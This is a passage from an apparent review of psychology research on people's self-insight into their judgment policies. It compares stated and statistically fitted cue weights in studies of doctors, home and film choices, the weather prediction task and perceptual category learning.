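| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| Signs of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 |
| Patient keen to have the treatment | 27 | 16 |
| Male patient | 25 | 5 |

The doctors accurately reported their use of cholesterol but claimed to use many more of the other cues than their ratings showed. Evans and colleagues plotted every stated weight against the matching fitted weight and found that doctors were usually correct when they said a cue had played no part, but less reliable when they said it had.

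Evans and colleagues suggest that the doctors knew which risk factors were medically important but could not combine so many of them in their heads. If so, the doctors had described something closer to the correct rule, as they had learned it, than to the way they made their judgments.

However, part of the gap probably comes from the statistics. With 130 cases and 13 cues, a fitted weight had to exceed very roughly 0.10 to 0.15 to count as significant, on a scale where 1 would mean that the doctor used nothing else. The average weight for cholesterol was 0.38, so a doctor who gave family history a quarter of the weight she gave cholesterol could have truthfully reported using it and still been counted as ignoring it. If no doctor had used family history, chance would have produced about one significant positive weight among the 33 doctors, but there were seven, and no significant negative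 ones.

Significance tests cannot explain the sizes of the weights, though. The typical doctor rated family history at 7 and cholesterol at 9, but in the fitted weights, cholesterol counted about six times as much as family history.

Smoking is a more interesting case because the doctors disagreed about it. Nineteen said they were less likely to prescribe to smokers and 11 said they were more likely to. In the ratings, 11 doctors were significantly less likely to prescribe to smokers and three were significantly more likely to. Some explained that the harm from smoking would outweigh any benefit from the drug, and others that they would withhold treatment until the patient changed their behaviour. An outsider would not guess these reasons for every doctor. But the totals do not show whether the doctors who said they penalised smokers were the ones who did, so it's hard to say how much personal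 insight the answers reflect.

*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), a later study of British family doctors, suggests where such stated weights come from. Researchers recorded what information 30 doctors chose to look at while deciding whether to prescribe. The doctors' ratings of each cue's influence resembled the pattern of what they had looked at, but not the weights the researchers inferred from their decisions. A doctor who checks every patient's family history but rarely changes her mind because of it may honestly remember it as part of the decision. This fits Ericsson and Simon's theory that people can report what they attended to. It would also explain the lopsided errors, since a doctor is unlikely to have used a cue she never looked at.

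### Disputes over the older verdict

By the time of the Plymouth study, the view that judges have little self-insight was widely accepted. It came largely from a 1971 review by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, who reported "serious discrepancies between subjective and computed relative weights". Judges seemed to overstate the weight they gave to minor cues and understate the weight they gave to major ones. Nisbett and Wilson cited the review to support their own argument.

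In 1978, John and Edwards thought that its conclusion was no longer justifiable, if it ever had been. They had a practical interest in the question, because decision analysts ask clients how important different considerations are and build models from the answers. Their main objection concerns what "weight" means.

Some of the older studies measured a cue's weight by the share of the variation in a judge's ratings that it accounted for. For unrelated cues, this share depends on the square of the effect. The doctor in the example above raised her rating by 40 points for high cholesterol and by 20 for diabetes. Squaring these effects gives 1,600 and 400, so cholesterol accounts for 80% of the variation that the two cues explain and diabetes for 20%. If she had said that cholesterol counted twice as much as diabetes, she would have described their effects on her ratings accurately, but a comparison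 with their shares of the variation would have made her seem to understate cholesterol and overstate diabetes.

Slovic had seen the difference in 1969, when he asked two stockbrokers to evaluate 128 companies described by 11 yes-or-no facts. By John and Edwards's account, the brokers' stated weights agreed closely with the sizes of the effects, and the shares of variation were more extreme than either. In 1976 Berndt Brehmer and Gudrun Qvarnström told people how heavily to weigh two cues and found that they treated the weights as sizes of effect. Some of the best-known evidence against self-insight therefore seems to come from researchers and judges understanding the word "weight" differently. This misunderstanding does not explain the results from Plymouth, because Evans and colleagues used weights that reflect the size of the effect.

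Researchers can also bypass the weights and check how well they predict. They compute a score for each case from the judge's stated weights and see how closely the scores follow the judge's actual ratings. Cook and Stewart did this in 1975 for judgments of applicants for financial aid, described by three facts, and for graduate school, described by seven. They tried seven ways of asking for weights, which made little difference. John and Edwards report how much of the variation in the ratings each set of weights explained:

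| | Equal weights for every cue | Stated weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial aid (three facts) | 62% | 74% | 80% |
| Graduate school (seven facts) | 39% | 53% | 66% |

Almost any sensible weights predict fairly well when cues are unrelated or tend to go together, so a high figure for stated weights proves little unless it is compared with the column for equal weights. The judges' stated weights achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement over equal weights for financial aid, and about half for graduate school. The judges knew a good deal about how they judged, though less when they had more facts to keep track of.

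In a 1972 study by Slovic and two colleagues, professional stockbrokers' stated weights matched their fitted weights less closely than business students' did. The correlation between average stated weights and average fitted weights was 0.34 for the brokers and 0.79 for the students. Slovic suggested that the students had only recently learned to evaluate shares and were still aware of the steps, whereas the brokers had come to do it more or less automatically. These correlations are between group averages over only eight facts, so they call for the same caution as Nisbett and Bellows's.

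A field study of job seekers by George Huber and colleagues, published in 1971, gives reason to question whether fitted weights are the right standard for judging stated ones. The researchers obtained each person's stated weights, fitted another set to the person's ratings of job descriptions, and later recorded which job the person took. Among 15 people with work experience, the stated weights ranked the chosen job first for ten, and the fitted weights for seven. Among 15 without experience, the figures were eight and two. The groups were small, and people do not always get the job they want. Still, a researcher who treated the fitted weights as the truth would have judged many of these people's reports inaccurate, even though the reports predicted their behaviour better than the fitted weights did.

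### Two models that can each go wrong

A mismatch between stated and fitted weights may come from the regression or from the interview, as Rakow warns, and the doctor in the example might blame the regression. Among patients with both high cholesterol and diabetes, a family history raised her rating by 10 points. Among patients with neither, it lowered the rating by 10. The regression averages these effects and gives family history a weight of zero, as if she had ignored it. With only one pair of patients of each type, she may just have been inconsistent. But she may also have a policy in which the meaning of one fact depends on the others, which an additive equation can't represent. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* provides some evidence that such dependencies matter. The study divided judges by whether their stated policies contained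 them. Stated and fitted models made very similar predictions for judges who described a simple weighted sum, and much less similar predictions for the others.

The interview can fail in the same way. A doctor who rates 13 cues from 0 to 10 cannot say "I only look at family history if the cholesterol is borderline." She also has to turn a habit into numbers, which is a separate skill from knowing her own policy. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, separated the two by asking judges to recognise their policies. The judges were poor at stating their weights but could pick out their own policy from among those of other judges. By Newell and Shanks's criteria, a request for numbers may not be sensitive enough to bring out what a judge knows.

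Recognition is also an easier test because a judge who knows only that salary mattered most to her can rule out every policy in which it did not, which may leave few candidates. The method gave less encouraging results with doctors. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* reports that 32 doctors, asked to find their own policies in sets that included other doctors', were no better at identifying the weights they had stated than the weights fitted to their decisions. If the doctors had a clear view of their policies and had merely struggled to express it, we might expect them to identify one set of weights better than the other.

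The weakness of Rakow's argument is that a defender of self-insight can use it to blame any mismatch on the method, much as Smith and Miller accused Nisbett and Wilson of explaining away any match. One way to test this defense is to check whether the mismatch predicts anything else, since pure measurement error would not. In *Evaluating Metacognition in Subjective, Multi-attribute Choice*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2023) compared the weights people stated with the weights inferred from their choices among songs, then had them listen to the three songs in their final choice. People with larger gaps between the two sets of weights tended to have chosen a song they enjoyed less than one of the others. The correlation was only 0.20, so the gap predicts little about any one person, but it does not seem to be just noise.

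Researchers can also test the method on artificial judges whose weights they have programmed. If the analysis cannot recover those weights, it should not be used to conclude that a real judge's stated weights are wrong.

### Morris and colleagues' test with homes and films

Morris and colleagues included this check in their work. Their five studies had 1,144 participants after exclusions, from American samples that matched the population in age, race and gender. In three studies, people made 100 choices between two options, each described in a table by nine attributes. Two of these used imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The other used real films, described by qualities such as plot and dialogue, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen.

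Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice, to discourage them from clicking through. The researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it later. Researchers have since adapted the task for language models.

Instead of fitting the same equation to everyone, Morris and colleagues allowed for three common shortcuts:

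- deciding on one attribute alone, such as size;
- picking out the attributes that matter and counting them all equally;
- noting which option is better on each attribute, but not by how much.

The choice of model can affect the estimated weights. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.40, the kitchen 0.35 and quietness 0.25. Home A scores 0.9 out of 1 for size and 0.4 for each of the others. Home B scores 0.3 for size and 0.6 for each of the others. If the person multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, they choose home A, by 0.60 to 0.48. If they only note which home is better on each attribute and add up the weights, they choose home B, by 0.60 to 0.40. A researcher who assumed that the person had used the first method would infer from the choice of home B that size mattered less to them than it did.

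A person who ignores the size of the differences can also rely on a single attribute or weight several equally. Together with full weighing, this gives six possible methods. The researchers calculated how probable each method was given each participant's 100 choices, penalizing methods flexible enough to fit almost anything. They first tested the procedure on simulated decision-makers. It identified the right shortcuts for over 80 to 90% of them and recovered their weights almost perfectly.

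Participants read a plain description of each shortcut, answered questions to show they understood it, and said how well it described their own choices. They also reported their weights in three ways: rating each attribute, ticking those they had cared about, and naming the one they had used most.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
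| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Reported the whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The figures that exclude single-attribute users are fairer, because about half the participants in the studies of homes relied on one attribute and could score a perfect correlation just by naming it. The researchers combined the three formats according to which methods best fitted a person's choices. Someone who had used only size but believed they had weighed six attributes could therefore still score well on the weights by naming size as the most important. The results changed little when the researchers analysed the weights in other ways. They also remained when the researchers left out attributes that a person claimed to have ignored,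 so people were not scoring well merely by knowing what they had disregarded.

Participants knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Random guessing among the six methods would have been right 17% of the time, so they did two to three times as well as chance, but most of them got at least one shortcut wrong. Some of those errors may have come from the fitting procedure, which occasionally misidentified simulated decision-makers too. Even so, a person may have good reason to say they used size and location but be mistaken about whether they traded one off against the other. Predicting a choice from a stated rule requires knowing both which attributes the person used and how they combined them.

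Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the characteristics the researchers measured reliably predicted accuracy, including reasoning ability, experience with the kind of choice, and people's ratings of how introspective they were.

### Deciders, observers and experts

A high correlation between stated and fitted weights could still come from good guessing, so in the remaining two studies Morris and colleagues compared the people who had made the choices (the deciders) with matched observers. Each observer clicked on every option that one decider had chosen, then answered the same questions about that decider's weights and method. Only the observers earned more for more accurate answers.

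Deciders still did better than observers. For homes, the average correlation with the fitted weights was 0.80 for deciders and about 0.63 for observers. For films, it was 0.57 and about 0.32. Deciders were also 24 to 35% more likely to report the whole method correctly, although the statistical evidence for that difference is weaker.

By Nisbett and Wilson's test, these people had some knowledge that an outsider lacked. But for homes, observers who had only watched the choices achieved most of the same accuracy without it.

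Morris and colleagues consider two possible sources of the deciders' private knowledge. A person might have noticed, while choosing, that size kept deciding their choices. Or they might have known for years that they hate small homes, and reported that without observing anything about the 100 choices. If long acquaintance with one's own tastes explained the result, people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films should have given more accurate reports, but they did not. Observers who resembled their decider in age, race and similar respects were no more accurate than those who did not, which counts against an explanation based on theories shared by people of similar backgrounds. Neither result rules out private theories. The researchers propose a stricter test, in which an experimenter changes how people choose in a way they would not expect, for example with subtle visual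 cues, and checks whether their reports change to match.

The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation for homes. Their average prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. The same experts predicted that 36% of people would report the whole method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

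### Why the newer results are better, and how far they reach

Morris and colleagues attribute much of the contrast with research from the 1970s and 1980s to that research's use of a single additive model for everyone. This probably explains only part of the difference. A regression would give someone who relies on one attribute a single large weight and eight weights near zero, which is roughly right. It would do worse with people who ignore the size of differences, and random error would produce small weights for attributes that a person never used. The newer studies also asked clearer questions and told people in advance to watch how they chose. In addition, the doctors in Plymouth knew what a good prescriber ought to consider, which may have influenced their reports, whereas there is no professional standard for how much a kitchen should matter.

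*What You Bring to the Table*, a thesis on food choice (Farber, 2026), repeated the older finding that stated and inferred weights agree poorly. Farber gave 471 people 27 choices between foods that differed on nine attributes, then had them rank the attributes by importance. The top-ranked attribute matched the one that best explained the person's choices for only 12.9% of participants, while picking one of nine at random would give 11%. Farber concluded that people had limited awareness of how they chose food. But 27 choices amount to three per attribute, and Farber could not identify any systematic strategy for 53.8% of the participants. Morris and colleagues found in simulations that they needed about 100 choices to estimate one person's weights and method accurately. As Rakow warned, if the fitted policy is mostly noise, even a perfect report will fail to match it. Food may also be harder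 to introspect about than housing, but this comparison cannot show whether it is.

The favourable results show that people can recognise and rate their strategies, but not how well they would have stated them unaided. Participants saw the nine attributes listed in every choice and again in every question, so they never had to work out what they had been responding to. A tenant who visits real flats may be swayed by the light or the smell of the stairwell without naming it. The researchers also supplied the descriptions of the shortcuts. Before asking any other questions, they had people explain in their own words how they had chosen, but their published analysis does not use those answers.

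Finally, these choices were matters of preference, so none was right or wrong, and participants had held their tastes for years. Someone who learns to predict an outcome from unfamiliar cues has to acquire the weights during the experiment, and has no long-standing opinions to draw on when asked what those weights were.

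## Self-insight in the weather prediction task

The weather prediction task is a widely used laboratory test of this kind of learning. People predict rain or sunshine from cards that mean nothing to them at the start. Psychologists designed the task in the 1990s to study learning without awareness, and early results suggested that people could learn what the cards meant without knowing that they had. Kemény (2014) recounts in *Self-insight in probabilistic categorization* that patients with amnesia at first predicted about as well as healthy people, but could answer almost no questions about the task afterwards. Patients with Parkinson's disease could answer the questions, but early on they predicted no better than chance.

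### Four cards and 14 patterns

On each trial, the person sees one, two or three of four cards, each with a different geometric design. The cards can form 14 combinations, or patterns. The person predicts rain or sun and then sees what the weather was.

No card is completely reliable. In the original version, the outcome was rain on about 75% of the trials with one card and 57% of the trials with another. The other two cards went with sun at the same rates. Several later studies raised these figures to 80% and 60%. *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* (Bochud-Fragnière, Banta Lavenex and Lavenex, 2022) lists the outcomes of every pattern in such a version, which used cartoon sea animals instead of cards and snow instead of rain.

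One of their patterns, in terms of cards and rain, combines the strong rain card with the weak sun card. It came up six times in 100 trials, and rain followed five times. The best answer is therefore "rain", and researchers count it as correct all six times, even on the trial when the sun came out.

Someone who gave the best answer to every pattern would have predicted the weather correctly on 84 of the 100 trials. Someone who looked only at the strong rain card, answering "rain" when it was there and "sun" when it was not, would have been correct on 80. As with the sorted lines, one cannot tell from a high score which strategy a person used.

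### Matching people to strategies

Gluck, Shohamy and Myers (2002), in *How do People Solve the "Weather Prediction" Task?*, looked for better evidence in people's answers to each pattern. They took their list of possible strategies from participants' accounts of what they had done. The last column shows how each strategy would apply to the pattern above.

| Strategy | How it works | Strong rain card with weak sun card |
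|---|---|---|
| Multi-cue | Take account of every card | Rain |
| One-cue | Go by whether one particular card is present | Rain for someone watching either strong card, sun for someone watching either weak card |
| Singleton | Learn what each card means when it appears alone, and guess otherwise | A guess |

To score a strategy, Gluck and colleagues compared the number of times a person answered "rain" to each pattern with the number the strategy predicted. They summed the squared differences, then divided by the sum of the squares of the number of times each pattern had appeared. A score of 0 meant a perfect match. They assigned each person the lowest-scoring strategy if its score was below 0.1.

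Suppose someone answers "rain" to the example pattern four times out of six. The multi-cue strategy predicts six "rain" answers and the singleton strategy predicts three, so the squared differences are 4 and 1. This pattern therefore counts in favour of the singleton strategy, even though the person gave the best answer twice as often as the other.

Gluck and colleagues used this method to identify a strategy for 59 of 60 participants. Most started with the singleton strategy (about 80 to 90%, according to *Generalized lessons about sequence learning*), and the other two became more common after the first 100 trials. Participants often reported a different strategy from the one the method identified. According to Kemény, most could not report a strategy, and those who did were unlikely to name the right one. This poor result is surprising because the list of strategies came from participants'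 own descriptions.

### Asking about each card

In *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning* (2006), David Lagnado and colleagues had people rate how well each card predicted the weather and how important it was to their own predictions, rather than describe an overall strategy. The first rating concerns the correct rule, and the second concerns the person's response strategy. People gave the ratings after each block of trials in one experiment and after every trial in another. By Newell and Shanks's criteria, these questions were more immediate than one asked at the end of the task, and more sensitive because they reminded people of each card.

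Lagnado and colleagues compared the ratings of importance with weights inferred from people's answers. A single regression on the whole session, like those in the studies of doctors, would have mixed a learner's early guesses with their later answers, so the researchers used *rolling regression*. They fitted a regression to trials 1 to 50, then to trials 2 to 51, and so on, to see how the weights changed.

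Because there are only two possible answers, the regression estimates the probability of each. In the version described here, every card has a weight, which is positive if the card makes the person more likely to answer "sun" and negative if it makes them more likely to answer "rain". The probability of answering "sun" is 1 / (1 + e^−T), where T is the sum of the weights of the cards on the table.

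If a learner gives the strong rain card a weight of −2 and the weak sun card a weight of 0.5, then T is −1.5 when both cards appear, and the probability that the learner answers "sun" is about 18%. The regression finds the weights that make the learner's actual answers most likely.

People soon learned what the strong cards predicted. They learned about the weak cards later and rated them as less important. These ratings resembled the weights from the regressions, and Lagnado and colleagues concluded that people had accurate knowledge of both the task and their own judgments. They also argued that many of the strategies in the 2002 study were illusory. A person who is gradually learning about all four cards will for a while give inconsistent answers that can look like a simpler strategy.

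In 2007, Newell, Lagnado and Shanks tested whether this knowledge depended on how people had learned. Some participants predicted the weather and received feedback, while others saw the cards together with the weather. Psychologists had thought that feedback produced something like a habit, and that observation produced conscious knowledge. If so, people who learned from feedback should have given less accurate ratings. Kemény reports that the results were similar for both groups.

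These studies are good evidence that people knew what the cards predicted, but weaker evidence of self-insight, because the learners mostly relied on the cards that predicted best. Someone who knew that the squares usually meant rain could have inferred that they had relied on the squares, without remembering doing so. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare the ratings with those of matched observers, or study learners who had relied on a card that predicted poorly.

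Evans, who also worked on the Plymouth study of doctors, reached a less favourable conclusion with other colleagues in 2003. They used a related task in which some cues were irrelevant and the feedback included random noise. After training, participants judged cases without feedback and rated each cue's relevance. The researchers compared these ratings with weights from a regression on each person's judgments, and concluded that people had only partial access to the processes behind their judgments.

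In the harder versions of this task, people gained little explicit knowledge but kept acting on what they thought they knew, which made their judgments worse. Someone who reports one of these mistaken beliefs may therefore be describing their own behaviour accurately, like the learner who sorted lines by length alone.

Other experiments also found that conscious knowledge influences predictions in the weather task. In Price's *Distinguishing the contributions of implicit and explicit processes to performance*, a change designed to disrupt implicit learning affected neither people's accuracy nor their strategies, but one designed to disrupt explicit learning had an effect.

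Kemény asked primary school children after every prediction whether they had guessed, used intuition, thought they knew the answer, remembered it or known a rule. By the last of four blocks, the children could tell to some extent when they knew something. They did better than chance when they said they had remembered the answer or known a rule, but not when they said they had guessed or used intuition.

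However, Kemény also tested a control group for whom the weather was essentially random. These children claimed to remember or know a rule about as often as the others did. The comparison is rough, because only 15 children in one group and 17 in the other had enough answers of each kind to analyse. Still, it is a reason not to treat a claim to know a rule as evidence that a rule existed.

### More strategies, and changes of strategy

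Other researchers found problems with how Gluck and colleagues had classified people. In *Strategies in probabilistic categorization* (2006), Meeter, Myers and colleagues extended the list to 14 strategies. In one, for example, a person counts the cards pointing to rain and those pointing to sun, treating weak and strong cards alike. They also looked for changes of strategy by fitting the strategies to short runs of 24 trials, after checking with simulations that this method could work.

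Their list also included random answering, which covered people who were guessing, switching back and forth, or doing something the researchers had not thought of. They argued that Gluck and colleagues had wrongly counted such people as using the singleton strategy, and the arithmetic supports them. With the patterns in Bochud-Fragnière and colleagues' version, someone who answered "rain" about half the time to every pattern would score about 0.06 against the singleton strategy, below the cutoff of 0.1. If such a person had said "I was just guessing", the researchers would have counted an accurate report as a mistake.

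*Effect of emotion on hippocampal-dependent associative binding* further divides the multi-cue strategy into two forms, maximizing and matching. A maximizer always gives the more likely answer, while a matcher gives each answer about as often as it is correct.

If strategies change suddenly, rolling regression may also mislead, because it models learning as a gradual change in the weights. Meeter, Radics and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic categorization*, compared the two methods on the answers of 30 students from the 2002 study. They used each method to predict a student's next answer from the previous 30.

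The two methods predicted the students' answers about equally well, but neither did very well. Rolling regression was wrong about 30% of the time. Strategy analysis made fewer wrong predictions, but it made no prediction on nearly half the trials, because the strategy it had identified involved guessing. On the few trials where the methods gave opposite predictions, the students' answers agreed with strategy analysis about two thirds of the time. If a student's answers were hard to predict with one method, they were nearly always hard to predict with the other.

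In some students, the weights jumped abruptly at about the trial where strategy analysis had detected a switch. Large jumps were more common than they would have been if the weights had changed steadily. Meeter and colleagues were cautious about this result, since learning could be gradual without being perfectly steady. But the jumps suggest some people do adopt and drop rules, as they often say they do.

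Bochud-Fragnière and colleagues then showed that a low score is weak evidence that a person used a particular strategy. They gave 22 adults 100 trials each, and 20 of them did better than chance. On average, 6.5 of the 12 strategies scored below 0.1 per person. Picking the lowest score would have given each person a single label, but the lowest scores were often close together.

As a group, the 20 successful participants gave the best answer more often than chance on every pattern that had one, except the two in which both strong cards appeared with a weak one. The strong cards cancel out in those patterns, so the weak card should decide the answer. Participants knew what the weak cards meant when they saw them alone, but did not seem to use that knowledge here.

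Bochud-Fragnière and colleagues concluded that most participants had ranked the cards, relying mainly on the strong ones and secondarily on the weak ones, but guessing when the strong cards disagreed. The 2006 list already included a strategy that produced the same answers, called "all but two strong cards". Bochud-Fragnière and colleagues renamed it the *hierarchical* strategy and proposed how people arrived at those answers. They also added a strategy that previous lists had missed, in which people use the two strong cards and ignore the weak ones.

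But the averages do not show that most people used the hierarchical strategy. A hypothetical group of 20 might contain nobody who uses it. Ten know what each card means alone and in a pair whose cards predict the same weather, and they guess in all other cases. Five watch only the strong rain card, and five watch only the strong sun card. The table compares how often this group would give the best answer with the rates Bochud-Fragnière and colleagues observed.

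| Cards shown | Observed | Everyone uses the hierarchical strategy | Imagined mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that agree | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| One strong card | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Two that agree and a weak one that does not | 73% | 100% | 75% |
| One weak card | 69% | 100% | 75% |
| A strong card and a weak one that disagree | 66% | 100% | 75% |
| Both strong cards and a weak one | 54% | 50% | 50% |

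People make mistakes while learning, so the observed figures do not rule out the hierarchical strategy. But the mixed group would also do better than chance on every row except the last. A researcher cannot use a group average to check whether one person's report is accurate, because the average does not show what that person did.

### Accurate reports that could count as wrong

These problems change how we should read the mismatch Gluck and colleagues found. Suppose a participant truthfully said, "I went by the two strong cards, and used the others when neither was there." The 2002 list had no such strategy. With the patterns in the later study, this person's answers would score about 0.01 against the multi-cue strategy, so they would appear to have weighed every card.

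Someone who used only the two strong cards would fit the multi-cue and one-cue strategies about equally well, and either label would contradict an accurate report. Someone who switched strategies halfway through could also describe the later one correctly but give a report that doesn't match a label based on the whole session.

The published classifications don't show how many of the reports were wrong for these reasons. Meeter and colleagues reanalysed the predictions in the 2002 data, but not what people had said about them. Some participants probably misdescribed what they were doing.

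The ratings in the 2006 study do not contradict this, because they required less self-insight. A person can know that the squares mattered most to them but be unable to explain what they did when the squares and circles disagreed, much like the people who chose homes and films for Morris and colleagues. Both sets of results from the weather task may therefore be partly right.

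## Stated rules compared with fitted boundaries in perceptual categories

In the weather task, even a perfect learner gets some answers wrong because the outcomes are partly random. Psychologists have also designed categories with very little randomness, which people can learn but should have trouble describing. If people sort these items well but state the wrong rule, they may not know how they sorted them, but that conclusion depends on how reliably researchers worked out what they did.

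### Categories that are easy or hard to put into words

In a *rule-based category*, the best boundary is easy to put into words. If the items are lines that vary in length and orientation, the rule might be "short lines are A" or "short, upright lines are A and the rest are B". The second rule is a *conjunction*, because a line must pass two tests to count as an A.

The best boundary of an *information-integration category* combines the features in a way that is hard to put into words. For example, under the earlier rule, a line is an A if its length L exceeds its steepness S. The rule is easy to write down when both features run from 0 to 100, but a volunteer sees only lines, and it is not obvious what it means for a line to be longer than it is steep.

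Each line can be plotted as a point on a graph with length on one axis and steepness on the other. A rule about length alone splits the graph with a boundary at right angles to the length axis. A conjunction cuts off a rectangular corner, and the rule "A if L exceeds S" gives a diagonal boundary.

In 1998 F. Gregory Ashby and colleagues proposed COVIS (competition between verbal and implicit systems), a theory of how people learn both kinds of category. The verbal system tests rules that a person can put into words, and keeps or drops each one depending on feedback. It relies on working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. The implicit system gradually links lines of a certain appearance with a response, through procedural learning like that used in riding a bicycle. It needs feedback soon after each answer. People tend to start with rules, and the implicit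 system takes over if the rules do not work well enough.

According to COVIS, people should be able to state their rule when their verbal system controls their answers, but not when their implicit system has taken over. Nisbett and Wilson doubted people's reports about causes in general, whereas COVIS predicts which learners will give poor reports.

### How researchers fit a boundary to a person's answers

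Researchers who test COVIS usually infer each person's strategy by decision-bound analysis. They fit several models to the person's answers, each with a boundary of a different shape, and label the person with the strategy of the best-fitting model. Edmunds and colleagues used four kinds of model in their 2015 study:

| Model | What the person does | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional | Compares length, or orientation, with a cutoff | The cutoff and the noise |
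| Conjunction | Compares each feature with its own cutoff, then combines the results | Two cutoffs and the noise |
| Diagonal | Divides the graph along a straight line at any angle | The slope, the intercept and the noise |
| Random | Guesses | None |

Researchers who favour COVIS take the one-dimensional and conjunction models as signs of the verbal system, and the diagonal model as a sign of the implicit one.

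The noise parameter allows for mistakes in seeing the line or applying the cutoff. Suppose someone answers A for lines longer than 50, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. A line of length 60 is one standard deviation past the cutoff, so the model predicts the answer A 84% of the time. For a line of length 51, it predicts A only 54% of the time. The model's likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all the answers the person gave, and a computer searches for the parameters that maximize it.

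A model with more parameters can fit almost any answers better, so researchers penalise it. Edmunds and colleagues used Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which is 2k − 2 ln(likelihood), where k is the number of parameters. The preferred model is the one with the lowest AIC. Many other researchers use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which replaces 2k with k ln(n), where n is the number of answers. For 60 answers, each parameter adds about 4.1 points to the BIC, compared with 2 points to the AIC.

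Researchers can also calculate a model's *Akaike weight*, which estimates the probability that it is the best of the models tried. The weight is e^(−d/2) divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the models, where d is a model's AIC minus the lowest AIC. The table shows invented results for one person who has sorted 60 lines.

| Model | ln(likelihood) | AIC | BIC | Akaike weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
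| One-dimensional | −30.0 | 64.0 | 68.2 | 0.24 |
| Conjunction | −28.6 | 63.2 | 69.5 | 0.36 |
| Diagonal | −28.5 | 63.0 | 69.3 | 0.40 |
| Random | −41.6 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 0.00 |

AIC selects a diagonal boundary for this person, and a follower of COVIS would conclude that the implicit system was in control, but BIC selects a one-dimensional rule. The weights show that the person's answers hardly distinguish the three strategies, so these results give a researcher no good reason to disbelieve the person if they say "short, upright lines were A".

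### What 80 people said about the lines they had sorted

Edmunds and colleagues ran their first experiment to check a result that had supported COVIS. In 2002 Ashby and two colleagues reported that people learned information-integration categories better when they answered first and then got feedback than when they saw the correct label before each line. The type of training made little difference for rule-based categories. But the rule involved only one feature, while the information-integration categories involved two. Edmunds and colleagues therefore used a conjunction rule, so that people had to attend to both length and orientation for both types of category.

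The participants were 80 people from the University of Exeter, 20 for each combination of category and training. Each person sorted 600 lines in ten blocks of 60, which alternated between training and tests without labels or feedback. Each line stayed on the screen for half a second. About 5% of the lines fell on the wrong side of the best boundary, so the highest accuracy anyone could expect was 95%. At the end, a questionnaire asked participants whether they had used a particular strategy and, if so, to describe it.

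Feedback helped about as much with one kind of category as with the other, contrary to what COVIS predicts. People also learned the two kinds about equally well, so a difference in their reports could not simply reflect a difference in accuracy.

Two of the researchers coded the reports independently. They counted a report as information-integration if the person had tried to compare the two features directly, as in "longer than it was upright", or had classified by overall similarity. They agreed completely about who had reported a strategy, and their agreement about which strategy it was came to 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

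Among people who reported a strategy, 44.8% of those with rule-based categories stated the correct rule, while nobody with information-integration categories did. Edmunds and colleagues concluded that the rule-based conjunction was easier to put into words, as its designers had intended.

These figures compare the stated rule with the correct rule, and they provide little evidence about self-insight. Thirteen people given rule-based categories reported a conjunction, as did 12 given information-integration categories. The two groups were therefore almost equally likely to report one, but a conjunction was correct only for the rule-based categories. Some of the 12 may have accurately described a strategy that did not quite suit the category.

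To assess self-insight, Edmunds and colleagues compared the reports with the fitted models. Their comparison covers 66 people:

| Category and best-fitting model | Reported one feature | Reported a conjunction | Reported both features, unclearly | Reported a diagonal or overall similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, one-dimensional | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Rule-based, conjunction | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
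| Rule-based, diagonal | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Information-integration, one-dimensional | 8 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Information-integration, conjunction | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Information-integration, diagonal | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Of the 47 people whose answers best fitted a one-dimensional or conjunction model, 29 reported the same kind of rule. If the reports had been unrelated to the models, about 20 would have matched. Edmunds and colleagues thought the agreement reasonable, although 18 reports did not match. Matching was also a fairly loose standard, because the coders recorded the type of rule but not the cutoffs, so "short lines are A" could count as a match without specifying how short.

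In the models, a diagonal strategy best fitted the answers of 19 people in the table, but all 19 reported using an explicit rule instead.

Reports matched the fitted models more closely in a second experiment, in which 40 new participants learned an easier conjunction and answered a more specific question about their strategy. A conjunction best fitted the classifications of 30 people. Of these, 22 reported a conjunction, and another six mentioned both features without making clear how they had combined them. When a category has a simple rule and people learn it well, most of them seem able to report it. But this experiment cannot show whether they were remembering their strategy or stating a rule they had worked out about the category, because the same conjunction would be correct in either case.

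### Did people misdescribe their strategies, or did the model mislabel them?

The 19 people may have used an implicit strategy and, when asked for a rule, stated one they had not been using. Or they may have used the rule they stated, even though a diagonal boundary happened to fit their answers better than a model of that rule did.

Misdescription would fit COVIS well. Suppose someone tries several rules, and the implicit system takes over after 200 lines. When they fill in a questionnaire 400 lines later, the rules are the only part of the experience they can put into words, so they may sincerely offer one as the explanation for everything they did. By Newell and Shanks's standard of immediacy, the question came too late to rule this out.

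Edmunds, Milton and Wills (2018), in *Due process in dual process*, gave two reasons to doubt that people had misdescribed themselves. Verbal reports had predicted people's performance in other tasks, including the weather task, and such reports usually miss some of what people know, so they should understate the use of explicit rules. Neither reason is decisive, because the ratings in the weather task were only weak evidence of self-insight, and the second argument fails if people make up rules because someone asked for one. Edmunds and colleagues acknowledged that people might be biased towards rule-like answers, or might be confabulating.

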